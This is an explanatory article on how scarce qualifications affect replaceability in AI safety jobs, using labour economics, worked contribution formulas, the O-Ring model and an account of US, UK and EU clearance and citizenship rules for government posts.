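# Scarce qualifications and replaceability in AI safety jobs

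## Replaceability and the kinds of scarce qualification

Replaceability is the extent to which a job's results would be the same if someone else held it. It matters to people who choose work for the good it does, because a job can produce a great deal while the particular person in it adds little beyond what a replacement would. The term is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and careers, and it was an early theme of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It is relevant to AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because many employers in the field say they cannot find people with the qualifications they need.

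The usual example comes from 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, written in 2015 by the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If they had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired a different surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's counterfactual contribution (what happens if a person takes a job, minus what would have happened had they not) is therefore smaller than 100 lives. In a 2020 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd supposed for illustration that the true figure was 10.

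The example does not fix that figure, and by 2015 Todd thought that people were treating it as always close to zero. Some had decided against jobs at good nonprofits because they thought someone else would do the work, while others had used the same reasoning to excuse harmful jobs in finance. Todd apologised for early presentations that had encouraged this, and gave reasons to expect a larger figure. The most important reason for scarce qualifications is that an employer who loses a skilled candidate often cannot find a suitable substitute at the same salary, in which case the job stays empty. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, compares the job-holder with "the next most likely candidate", which assumes that there is one.

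An employer's first choice may be much better than the replacement hire, the person who would get the job if the first choice turned it down. The replacement hire is also free to do something else useful if the first choice accepts. Todd gave no count of unfilled jobs and relied on organisations' own reports that they struggle to hire. His 2015 essay therefore shows that replaceability can be low in skilled work, but gives little help in estimating how low it is in a particular job.

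### How many jobs one more worker adds

Part of this problem is how many jobs of a certain type are added when one more person becomes willing to do them. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan applied a standard economic approach to this question in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014). In a market with many employers and many similar workers, the newcomer lowers pay by a tiny amount. Employers then hire slightly more people, and some existing workers leave for other occupations, so the net gain is between zero and one job.

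The number of jobs that one extra applicant adds depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. If e_d is the elasticity (responsiveness to pay) of employers' demand and e_s is the elasticity of workers' supply, the gain is e_d / (e_s + e_d). The gain is half a job if both are equally responsive, and two thirds of a job if employers are twice as responsive as workers. These figures are averages, since one extra applicant usually has no measurable effect but occasionally leads an employer to make a hire that would not otherwise have happened.

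O'Keeffe-O'Donovan put the gain below one half in banking and consultancy, because people in those fields move easily into other work, and perhaps between one half and one in charities, because charity workers tend to stay even when pay falls. The gain is close to zero where a profession caps its numbers, as with training places for barristers and doctors in Britain. These figures are guesses informed by theory. Studies have put the pay elasticity of nurses' labour supply to a single hospital as low as 0.1 and as high as 3.8, and almost nobody has measured it for the jobs an altruistic applicant is likely to consider. In the 2020 interview, Todd guessed that supply and demand cut a person's apparent impact by about half on average.

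O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought the whole framework should be dropped for highly specialised jobs, because it treats workers as roughly interchangeable and assumes employers can hire as many as they want at the going wage. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, had said openly that it found it hard to hire people who met its very specific criteria. An employer with such unmet demand hires everyone who meets its standard, a practice known as threshold hiring, so each person who joins adds nearly one whole job. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected this to be rare at entry level and more common as people gain specialised skills.

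Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, made the same observation about Jane Street, a trading firm that in Kuhn's account was growing as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that somebody has to set the hiring threshold. He argued that employers will gradually raise it if more good people enter the field and lower it if people leave, so the long-run result moves back towards what supply and demand would predict.

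Both can be right, over different periods. A young organisation that has fifty people and could usefully employ a thousand may take many years to reach the point where Christiano's adjustment takes effect, as Todd noted in 2020, and most people hold a job for only a few years. Because AI safety has grown so quickly, the threshold picture is probably the better guide to the next hire or two, at least at employers with the money and managers to take on more people.

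### Who employs people in AI safety

The people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, according to Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Some work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they study how models misbehave or build protections into the products. Others work at nonprofits. METR, which tests new models for the companies and for outsiders, had only 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with METR's head. Other nonprofits write policy proposals or train newcomers. Universities employ professors and doctoral students to work on AI safety, though Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that the companies are drawing both away. Governments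 run testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and a unit of the US Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute, and they also need officials who can write and enforce rules. Funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy have small staffs that decide which of the nonprofits and academics get money. These employers hire under very different conditions. A company can double its offer to a candidate it wants, while a government department usually has a pay scale and a list of formal requirements.

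### Four kinds of scarcity

The qualified pool for a job is everyone who meets its requirements, whether or not they apply. The pool can be small for several reasons, which determine whether money, time or better recruitment could enlarge it.

The most rigid case is an eligibility rule, a requirement in law or official policy that the hiring manager cannot drop. For example, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most general AI models, normally cannot hire a Canadian or Indian engineer as a technical specialist, however good, because the Commission generally recruits only EU citizens. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), which reports on an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, lists European citizens with a knowledge of AI among the profiles that employers found hardest to get. Security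 clearance, an official decision that a person may receive classified information, similarly restricts who can fill intelligence and defence posts, but a citizen can sometimes obtain it after being hired.

Some qualifications are scarce because they take years of experience to gain, even though no rule bars newcomers from the work. An example is the experience of engineers who put safety measures into commercial AI models. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers and publishes studies of what employers need, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report describes a job in which changes that reduce harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People cannot learn this outside the leading companies, and it requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The companies mostly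 fill such jobs from their existing staff. Higher pay can move these engineers between employers, but it does little to increase their number in the short run.

In some jobs, the right person is hard to recognise. A research nonprofit that wants someone to choose their own questions and pursue them without supervision is looking for what the field calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and drop bad ones. No degree or exam certifies it. The managers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose judgement they already trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Even a three-month research fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Employers may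 therefore see far fewer qualified people than exist, because they miss those with excellent taste but no well-known referee. A better test might find these people without anyone needing more training.

The remaining kind of scarcity comes from combinations of qualifications that are each fairly common. An analyst who follows Chinese AI policy needs to read Mandarin and understand AI risk, and many thousands of people can do one or the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 of the people with a good grasp of AI safety reads Mandarin well, and that one in 20 has worked in government. If the two are unrelated, one in 1,000 has both, so a field of a few hundred people may have nobody who does. The 2025 survey seems to fit this pattern, since Barnes's list of hard-to-find profiles includes Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience and strong chiefs of staff.

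Shortages of people with a combination of qualifications are also the easiest of the four to relieve, because someone who has the qualification that takes longer to learn can often add the other. Several respondents told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship was enough AI background for someone with one to three years of relevant experience. An applicant who already speaks Mandarin could qualify within a year for a job that requires both Mandarin and AI safety knowledge, but an AI safety researcher with no Mandarin could not.

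A job can require more than one of these kinds of qualification. A government evaluator may need both the right citizenship and years of machine-learning work, and fewer people meet both requirements than either one alone.

### Qualified pool, applicants and hiring bar

It is easy to confuse the number of qualified candidates with the number of applicants. Good Structures, a blog by a recruiter who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations, describes roles that attract hundreds or thousands of candidates but still leave employers somewhat unhappy with their options. Not all of those organisations work on AI, but AI safety employers complain of the same pattern. If 600 people apply for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance and five of them hold one, the number of applications is almost no guide to replaceability.

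A candidate can also look irreplaceable only because few people applied. An employer may receive four applications because the salary is low or the advert reached few people, while hundreds of people could do the work. Without that candidate, the employer could have readvertised and found someone in a couple of months.

Unlike a citizenship rule, a high hiring bar is the employer's choice, and the employer can change it. MATS traced the very selective hiring in technical AI safety to a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring falls, so organisations hire only people who need little help. Many of those they reject could do useful work with more supervision. If the preferred candidate says no, the manager can relax the standard and spend more senior staff time on supervision. The shortage of supervisors also limits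 how far the threshold-hiring argument goes. A senior researcher who needs no supervision may well add a whole job, but a junior one who takes the only available mentor has probably displaced another junior. MATS also found that headcount limits held back growth in some larger organisations even where teams could absorb more people, and one more qualified applicant adds no job there.

People who clear a high hiring bar are not necessarily interchangeable, though. In the 2020 interview, Todd argued that the leading candidates in a crowded round can differ widely, and thought it plausible that the best would achieve twice as much as the marginal one. If so, the successful candidate still adds at least half of what they appear to achieve, even if a replacement was available immediately. That estimate rests on employers' impressions at the time of hiring, and later performance may not match them.

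METR's case shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. It was offering up to $503,000 a year in 2026, and its head told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. Low pay is therefore unlikely to explain the vacancies. It is still unclear whether very few people anywhere could do METR's evaluations, or whether more could and METR has set a standard that it might lower if it had more managers. A candidate can find out more easily than an outside observer by following Todd's 2015 advice to ask the employer what it would do if they turned the job down.

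## How a small qualified pool changes one person's contribution

An employer may truthfully tell a candidate that it has nobody else for a job, and the candidate may still add little by accepting. The work might be able to wait, or another employer might need the same person more. Scarcity implies a large counterfactual contribution only in combination with several other claims. For a job that requires some qualification C, the argument runs as follows:

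1. The job needs C.
2. Few people have C.
3. Few of those people would take this job.
4. So without the candidate, the job stays empty or someone does it much worse.
5. An empty or badly done job is costly.
6. Other employers need the candidate less.

If all of this is true, the candidate adds a lot by taking the job. Any of it can be false.

An advert can overstate what a job needs. An employer may ask for a doctorate in machine learning as a rough sign of ability, when an engineer with a strong record of working code would do as well. Sometimes the requirement is real but applies to only part of the work. If an analyst spends a fifth of their time on classified papers, a colleague with a security clearance might take over that fifth, which would open the rest of the job to many more people. The backgrounds of previous job-holders are often a better guide to what the job needs than the advert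 is.

Estimates of how many people have C depend on where one looks. Someone who counts only people already working in AI safety might find a dozen who can secure a computer cluster against a foreign intelligence service, but there may be hundreds more in banks and defence firms who have never seen an AI safety job advert. Unless C is all-or-nothing, like citizenship, the count also depends on how much of it is enough. A manager who accepts four years of machine-learning research experience instead of eight has a much larger pool.

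Willingness is usually easier to change than either of these, because an employer can raise pay or let people work from another city. The EA Forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* lists reasons a job may have no other takers, including low pay, low prestige, personal danger and a workload that soon drives people out. It recommends finding out why nobody else wants such a job before accepting it, since a job that ruins someone's health also reduces what they can do for the rest of their career.

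Even if few people are qualified and willing, an employer with one vacancy needs only one of them. A candidate's full contribution also lasts only until the employer could have recruited someone else. The same post gives the example of someone who already holds a government clearance when an emergency such as Covid-19 begins. Normal hiring is too slow, so for a while this person may be the only one who can do the work, even if several others would have beaten them in an ordinary hiring round.

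The harm from leaving a post empty depends largely on whether the work can wait. A safety test of a new AI model loses much of its value if the results arrive after the company has released the model. A training guide for new researchers could come out six months late with much less harm.

### A formula for the contribution

The argument can be turned into a calculation:

contribution = V(candidate) − [p × V(replacement hire) + (1 − p) × V(empty post)]

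V(candidate) is the value of the job's results over a fixed period if the candidate takes it, and p is the probability that somebody else takes it if the candidate does not. The part in square brackets is the expected value of the job's results without the candidate. The candidate then subtracts the counterfactual contribution they would have made in their best alternative job. The same calculation works for someone deciding whether to stay in a job, with the period starting on the day they would leave.

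Suppose a three-year job produces results worth 100 a year with the candidate and 80 a year with the replacement hire. While the post is empty, colleagues still do work worth 20 a year, which is the empty-post value. The units are arbitrary but the same throughout. With the candidate, the job produces 300 over three years.

If a replacement hire would start at once, the job would produce 240 without the candidate, so the candidate adds 60. If the replacement would start after eight months, the job would produce about 13 during the vacancy and 187 afterwards, or 200 in total, so the candidate adds 100. If nobody else would ever take the job, it would produce 60, so the candidate adds 240. Each month of vacancy adds 5 to the candidate's contribution, because a replacement hire produces 5 more per month than an empty post.

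In the 2020 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd called the ratio of a person's true impact to their apparent impact the replaceability factor. It is 20% in this job if the replacement starts at once and 80% if no one ever replaces the person. The name is confusing, as the interviewer remarked, because a high factor means the person is hard to replace. Todd's 2015 claim that skilled jobs often stay empty means that p is low in such work.

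The 100 a year must be the value this particular post adds, which can differ from the organisation's average. Todd's example was medicine in Britain, where around 100,000 doctors already treat the most urgent patients, so one more doctor does much less good than the average doctor appears to do. In a very small organisation, the next hire may add more than the average, because staff who have been doing a bit of everything can start to specialise.

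### From a small pool to the chance of a vacancy

The hardest input to estimate is p. A common approach is a funnel, which starts with everyone who has the central skill and multiplies by the share who meet each further requirement. For example, using invented shares, suppose 1,000 people have the technical skill for a job testing AI models for the government. If 40% are citizens, 400 remain. If 70% of those could obtain a clearance, 280 remain. If 10% of those would be willing to work for the government on its terms, 28 remain, including the candidate.

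Most of the other 27 have jobs, and few will be free to move when the post opens. If each has an independent 5% chance of being available, the chance that nobody is available is 0.95^27, or about 25%. If any replacement would start at once, and the post would otherwise stay empty for the full three years, the candidate's expected contribution is 0.25 × 240 + 0.75 × 60 = 105. With 270 others, the chance that nobody is available is about one in a million, so the candidate adds about 60, all of it from being better at the job than the replacement.

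| Other people in the pool | Chance that none is available | Candidate's expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 214 |
| 10 | 60% | 168 |
| 27 | 25% | 105 |
| 60 | 5% | 68 |
| 270 | about one in a million | 60 |

The effect of a small pool has almost disappeared by the time the pool reaches 60. A candidate who is one of 61 qualified people adds hardly more than one who is one of 271, but one of four adds substantially more than one of 11. Pool size matters because it affects how many other qualified people are likely to be available. In the middle row of the table, 27 others with a 5% chance each give an average of 1.35 available people. If people in this field almost never change jobs, and each has only a 1% chance of being available, there is a 7% chance that the employer finds nobody else, even with 270 others in the pool.

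These figures depend heavily on guesses that nobody can make precisely. If 20% of the clearable citizens are willing instead of 10%, the expected contribution falls from 105 to 71, and if only 5% are willing it rises to 152. The figures also assume that a post stays empty for three years after one failed search. If the employer instead advertises again every six months, and the availability of the 27 people is independent each time, the expected contribution is only about 70. But someone who declined in January because they dislike the pay will probably decline again in July, so the true figure for this job is probably between 70 and 105.

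Multiplying the shares also gives the wrong pool size if the requirements are correlated. Each share has to apply to the people left after the previous step, but the available figures usually describe the whole group. Suppose the 10% willing to work for the government comes from a survey of all 1,000 skilled people, so that 100 of them are willing. People who could never get a clearance may not have considered government work, so all 100 may be among the 280 clearable citizens. The candidate then has 99 potential rivals, and the expected contribution is 61. Alternatively, the clearable citizens may have the best offers from defence contractors, and only six of the 280 may be willing. The same three percentages would then leave the candidate with five rivals and an expected contribution of 199.

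The times when people are available may also be correlated. The 27 others may work at the same few companies and hold the same kind of shares, so that few leave in a good year and many look for work in a bad one. If each has a 1% chance of being available in half of all years and a 9% chance in the other half, the average is still 5%, but the chance that nobody is available rises from 25% to 42%. With 270 others, it rises from one in a million to about 3%. A candidate considering a government job in a boom year is therefore probably harder to replace than an estimate from average turnover would suggest.

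### How much better the candidate is than the replacement

The gap between the best candidate and the next best depends partly on how many people apply, but the calculation so far values the replacement hire at 80 a year whatever the size of the pool. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) describes simple simulations that drew applicants' productivity at random and compared the top two in hiring rounds of different sizes.

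If productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks quickly as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. In a large round, the second-best applicant is then nearly as good as the best. The gap grows instead if productivity follows a sufficiently unequal log-normal distribution, in which most people are fairly ordinary and a few are many times better, as with citations of academic papers. More applicants mean more people who might come close to the best one, but also a greater chance that the best one is exceptional. With the inequality assumed in the main simulation, the second effect is stronger, so the best applicant becomes harder to replace as the round grows.

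In the simulations, the gap stays constant as the pool grows when sigma, which measures how unequal people's output is, equals 0.4. Someone one standard deviation above the median then produces about one and a half times as much as the median person. That inequality is not extreme, so the gap could quite possibly grow with the pool in some AI safety jobs.

Suppose 270 others are qualified for the three-year job. If their productivity is close to normally distributed, the replacement might be worth 95 a year instead of 80, and the candidate would add only 15 over three years. If their productivity is very unequal, the replacement might be worth 70 a year, and the candidate would add 90. This is not far below the 105 that the candidate could expect to add with only 27 others, so one person may still add a lot in a crowded field.

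The gaps are probably smaller in practice. Very weak candidates tend not to apply, and neither do very strong ones who could get a more senior job. An organisation that hires ten people at once is choosing between the tenth and eleventh candidates, and in the log-normal simulation that gap was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Employers also misjudge candidates, and the gaps shrank in a further simulation where the employer's estimate could be wrong by a factor that typically ranged from 0.4 to 2.2. Misjudgement is especially relevant to research jobs because research taste is hard to assess.

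It is still uncertain how productivity is distributed among workers. 80,000 Hours cited some evidence that output is close to normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but suspected that the best people are far ahead in the most difficult and creative work, such as academic research. A candidate may therefore learn more from the size of the pool about the risk of a vacancy than about the quality of the replacement.

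### What the candidate and the replacement would otherwise do

The candidate's expected contribution of 105 in the government job has to be compared with what they would add in their best alternative. Suppose that is a nonprofit job with the same output figures, where a replacement of the usual quality is ready to start. The candidate would add 60 there, so the government job is better by 45. Now suppose the alternative is a three-year job that nobody else would take, where output would be 90 a year with the candidate and 20 a year with the post empty. The candidate would add 270 − 60 = 210 there, so the government job is worse by 105.

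A qualification that is scarce everywhere raises a person's contribution in several jobs at once, so it may not help them choose between those jobs. For example, governments, nonprofits and universities all find it hard to hire experienced machine-learning researchers. Citizenship usually makes no difference to a nonprofit that can hire from any country, but it can reduce the number of rivals for a government job that requires it. It can therefore favour the government job in a way that research experience alone does not.

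The formula also leaves out what the runner-up does if the candidate accepts the job. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a chain of software developers. The runner-up at one charity goes to a second charity and does better than the person it would have hired. That person goes to a third charity and replaces somebody barely qualified. Each employer gains a little, even though the first two candidates were almost equally good.

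Including this adds p times the value that the replacement hire contributes elsewhere. If that value is 40, the expected contribution in the pool of 28 rises from 105 to 135. If it is 180, the contribution is 240 whatever the size of the pool, because 180 is also what the replacement hire would have added to the original job (240 − 60). In that case, the candidate either fills a post that would have stayed empty or frees somebody else to do equally valuable work in another place. Todd made this point in the 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that one more capable person wanting to work on a problem should mean that more work gets done.

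On this view, scarcity matters only if the replacement hire would have less to do elsewhere. Arden Koehler, the interviewer, objected that if a field has only a hundred good jobs and the candidate takes the last one, the displaced person cannot get another. Todd agreed that the candidate would then be more replaceable, but noted that the displaced person could at least earn money in an ordinary job and donate some of it. A commenter on the EA Forum post went further, arguing that freeing an equally good candidate has no value unless a job would otherwise go unfilled.

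How far this applies to AI safety seems to depend on seniority. As the MATS interviews showed, organisations are short of people who can supervise, so a senior researcher who loses one job will usually find useful work in another. A junior applicant who loses a supervised place may find nothing comparable for a year. The contribution of a senior person with widely useful skills should therefore depend less on the size of the pool than in the first calculation. The size of the pool matters more when the replacement hire has skills with little use outside that job, or would leave the field without it.

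### Why one empty post can hold up a whole team

In the calculation above, leaving the post empty loses 80 a year, the difference between the 100 that the candidate would produce and the 20 that colleagues manage without them. The loss can be larger if other people's work depends on the post. The economist Michael Kremer set out the standard model of such dependence in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The paper takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because a cold launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

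Kremer described a product that requires n tasks and gave each worker a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always take 5% off its value. Leaving out machinery and other capital, output is n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where B is output per task if everybody works perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, halving quality in two tasks leaves a quarter of the output. Employers also cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones, which Kremer illustrated with chefs and quarterbacks.

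In a hypothetical team of five that tests AI models, one person designs the tests, another runs the secure computers, a third interprets classified information about threats, a fourth checks the statistics and a fifth writes the findings. Perfect reports would be worth 500 a year. If everyone has a quality of 0.95, the reports are worth 500 × 0.95⁵, or about 387. If the person who interprets the classified information leaves and colleagues can do that task only at a quality of 0.3, the value falls to about 122. The loss is 265 a year, more than three times that person's equal share of the team's output. A replacement who is 80% as good as the person who left would still reduce the team's total output by a fifth, rather than by a fifth of one person's share.

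Suppose a vacancy in the three-year job reduces the value of colleagues' work by 50 a year. The empty post is then worth 20 − 50 = −30 a year, or −90 over three years. If nobody else would ever take the job, the candidate adds 390 instead of 240. With 27 others in the pool, the candidate's expected contribution rises from 105 to about 143.

The model also helps explain why an employer might prefer an empty post to a weak hire. A building firm could ordinarily hire a poor bricklayer at low pay, but Kremer noted that when the other builders are highly skilled, a poor bricklayer may spoil so much of their work that the firm would not want one at any positive wage. The firm benefits from interviewing many people to find someone as skilled as the rest of the team. High hiring bars may therefore make sense for AI safety teams whose members depend on each other's work, even if jobs stay open longer.

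Dependence can also reduce what one person adds. If the testing team has two vacancies, both covered at a quality of 0.3, its reports are worth about 39 a year. Filling one post raises this to 122, a gain of 84, which is less than a third of the gain from filling the same post in a complete team. A scarce specialist can easily overestimate their contribution by assuming the rest of the organisation is at full strength. To estimate it well, they need to know which other posts are empty and how good the people around them are.

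The vacancy's place in the process also matters. Kremer considered production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before more work goes into the product. Mistakes at late stages then do the most damage, because they destroy more finished work. His example was Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. If an official with a rare clearance has to approve every test report before it goes to ministers, leaving that post empty could make a year of other people's work useless, while a missing researcher at the start of the process would mean fewer reports.

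Kremer showed that the model fits broad facts about wages and firm size, but not that AI safety teams work this way. Many clearly do not. If five policy analysts each write a separate briefing, losing one analyst leaves the other four briefings as good as before, so an empty post loses roughly one person's work. The multiplication is most plausible where several specialists produce one report or system and an error by any of them can invalidate it.

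### When colleagues cover or the employer redesigns the job

Organisations can adapt when a post is hard to fill. Colleagues may take over the urgent work, or a manager may split a job that needs two rare skills between two people who have one each. The empty-post value of 20 would then be too low, and so would any estimate of p that counts only people who fit the original job description.

Jäger and Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers* (2022) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at firms with fewer than 30 employees, comparing these firms with similar ones where nobody had died that year. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. If the firms could easily have hired replacements, the remaining workers' pay would not have changed. Over five years, the remaining workers'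 combined gain averaged about €3,300, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings.

The pay gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the person who had died, as one would expect if they were the closest substitutes and the firm paid more to keep them. But when a manager or a worker in a highly skilled or specialised occupation died, pay fell for people in other occupations, apparently because their work was less valuable without the missing person, as in Kremer's model. Colleagues can therefore partly cover for a specialist, but mainly if they do similar work, and a small AI safety organisation may have only one person doing each kind of work.

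Jäger and Heining put the total cost of replacing a worker at about two years of the worker's salary. Employer surveys usually give around one month's pay for hiring and training, which excludes the cost of keeping colleagues and the loss of an unusually good worker. Jäger and Heining's estimate relies on an economic model, and it falls to about one year's salary if some of the rise in colleagues' earnings came from longer hours. The cost was higher where few local workers shared the dead worker's occupation, and this difference came from deaths in specialised occupations. *How Substitutable Are Workers*, a summary of the study on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that firms hired more from outside where many local workers had the right qualifications. This directly supports the idea that a small pool makes a person harder to replace. However, the evidence comes from ordinary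 German firms between 1975 and 2011, and salary costs to a firm are an imperfect measure of lost work on AI safety.

Covering a vacant post also takes colleagues' time from their other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies Kremer's model to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. A vacancy should have the opposite effect. If the statistician on the testing team spends two days a week running the secure computers, the computers keep working but the statistics get worse, which lowers the value of the whole report because the model multiplies the quality of the tasks. An employer might instead give part of the missing person's work to an AI system, which would raise the empty-post value while taking less of colleagues' time.

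Redesigning a job goes further than covering a vacancy because it changes which qualifications the employer needs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a bundle of steps that a firm assembles by weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. A long vacancy changes this balance. Two people with one rare skill each may need more meetings than one person with both, but the meetings are worth it if no such person exists. Employers can also avoid the shortage. Kremer described how McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import it. He also described how firms with less skilled workers choose simpler products with fewer tasks that can go wrong. Similarly, a testing team that cannot find a specialist in classified biological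 threats could use only public information and produce a less valuable but still useful report.

Suppose that in the three-year job the employer fails to find a replacement, gets work done at a rate of only 20 a year for eight months, and then reorganises to raise the rate to 60 a year. Without the candidate, the job produces about 153 over three years, so in that case the candidate adds 147 instead of 240. With 27 others in the pool, the expected contribution falls from 105 to about 82, or from 45 to 22 after subtracting an opportunity cost of 60. Reorganising like this is much harder when an eligibility rule covers the core of the job. A manager can give report-writing to anyone who writes well, but can give classified work only to staff with clearance.

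## Citizenship, security clearance and government posts

Government is the only employer in AI safety for which the law can make a qualification scarce. In the United States, a citizen with a Top Secret clearance may read threat reports that are closed to a better engineer without one. How much the clearance adds to that person's counterfactual contribution depends on how long a rival would need to get the same clearance and on whether the government has a post open. In 2026, the open post was often the harder condition to meet.

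### How someone gets a US clearance

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, sponsors them for a particular job. A student who hopes to test AI models for the government therefore cannot get a clearance first to become a stronger candidate.

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 restricts security clearances to US citizens, with few exceptions, so the sponsor checks citizenship first. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as US-born citizens. The job then determines the level of clearance. Officials class information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage a leak could do to national security. Staff who handle intelligence sources and methods also need approval for sensitive compartmented information, usually with a Top Secret clearance.

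The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators, most of them working for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records and, for Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then judge the file against 13 published guidelines. A favourable decision makes the person eligible for access to classified material, but they see only what their job requires.

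Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as a cleared person stays eligible. People who change employer can usually keep their clearance. Within the Department of War, DCSA takes about two days to accept a vetted person who moves at the same level or lower, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. But ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported complaints from contractors that an unresolved alert from the automated checks can stop someone from joining a new classified programme, and that they have no reliable timeline for resolving it.

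Non-citizens have one narrow route to classified work in the US. A contractor can request a limited access authorisation for a foreign national with an unusual skill that a contract urgently needs, if no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and covers only the material for that contract. The rule in effect makes being hard to replace a condition of access. A foreign AI specialist could in principle qualify, though not for a job that involves Top Secret intelligence.

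### Past drug use and foreign contacts

Federal law bars agencies from granting a security clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Adjudicators use their judgement about past use, considering how recent and frequent it was and whether it is likely to happen again. Lying about it on the form may hurt an application more than the drug use itself. In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but did not decide a case by itself.

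Many possible applicants never get as far as this judgement. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a late-2025 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (available on LawAI's website), warned that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage useful people, especially from places like Silicon Valley where drug use is more common. It recommended that agencies look back over a shorter period and grant more waivers to people with critical expertise. An engineer who assumes that taking a few tablets at a festival rules them out will not apply, so refusal statistics would understate the effect. Someone who knows how adjudicators treat old drug use may face less competition, because some rivals who could pass the process are unwilling to go through it.

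Adjudicators ask whether a relative, friend or business partner abroad could give a foreign government a hold over the applicant. The answer depends heavily on the country and the closeness of the tie. Ordinary professional acquaintance with foreign colleagues is not disqualifying, but applicants have to list close and continuing contacts, which gives investigators more to check. Most people in the United States with a doctorate in AI were born abroad, according to the surge-capacity report. Many have become citizens and can apply for clearance, but they are more likely than the average contractor to have parents or siblings in another country. Their US-born colleagues often have foreign friends, co-authors or spouses. AI researchers' cases therefore probably take longer than average, even when the outcome is favourable.

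### Nationality rules in Britain and the EU

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are civil servants, so it can hire British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, along with some EU citizens who have settled there. Its 2025 job adverts also encouraged others to apply, since it could sometimes make an exception. New staff had to pass a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record before starting. The institute strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and asked for higher clearance only for some posts.

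In Britain, residence is often a bigger obstacle than citizenship. Vetting officers normally expect about five years' residence for Security Check clearance, which gives regular access to secret material, and about ten for Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to top secret material. A British AI researcher who has spent eight years in California may therefore have more trouble getting cleared than a Canadian who has lived in London since university.

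The European AI Office restricts its jobs to EU citizens, but the Commission's staff rules allow exceptions. Only staff who handle EU information classified as Confidential or above need a clearance, and the authorities of their own member state vet them.

Citizenship therefore raises a candidate's contribution by different amounts in the three places. The AI Office normally cannot hire a Canadian or Indian engineer, but the British institute could, because both countries are in the Commonwealth. A British candidate there competes with people from dozens of countries, so their passport does little to make them hard to replace. An American candidate for a US government post competes only with other Americans, in a field where a large share of the experts are foreign nationals.

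### What the 2026 processing times measure

For a US citizen with the right skills, lacking a clearance mainly means a delay. Published figures for the length of that delay in 2026 differ by a factor of about four because they measure different periods.

| Source | What it times | Cases included | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs | Whole process, contractors' staff | All | 197 days | 243 days |
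| ClearanceJobs | Investigation only, contractors' staff | All | 59 days | 97 days |
| Performance Accountability Council | Investigation only, all DCSA cases | Fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

A new employee has to wait for the whole process, so the longest figures are the relevant ones. Of the 243 days for Top Secret, starting the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. The longest stage comes after the investigation, so officials can accurately report much faster investigations while applicants still wait eight months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026 reported the fastest investigations in over a decade. Its targets for the whole process are 40 days for Secret-level cases and 75 for Top Secret-level ones, less than a third of the time contractors' staff were waiting.

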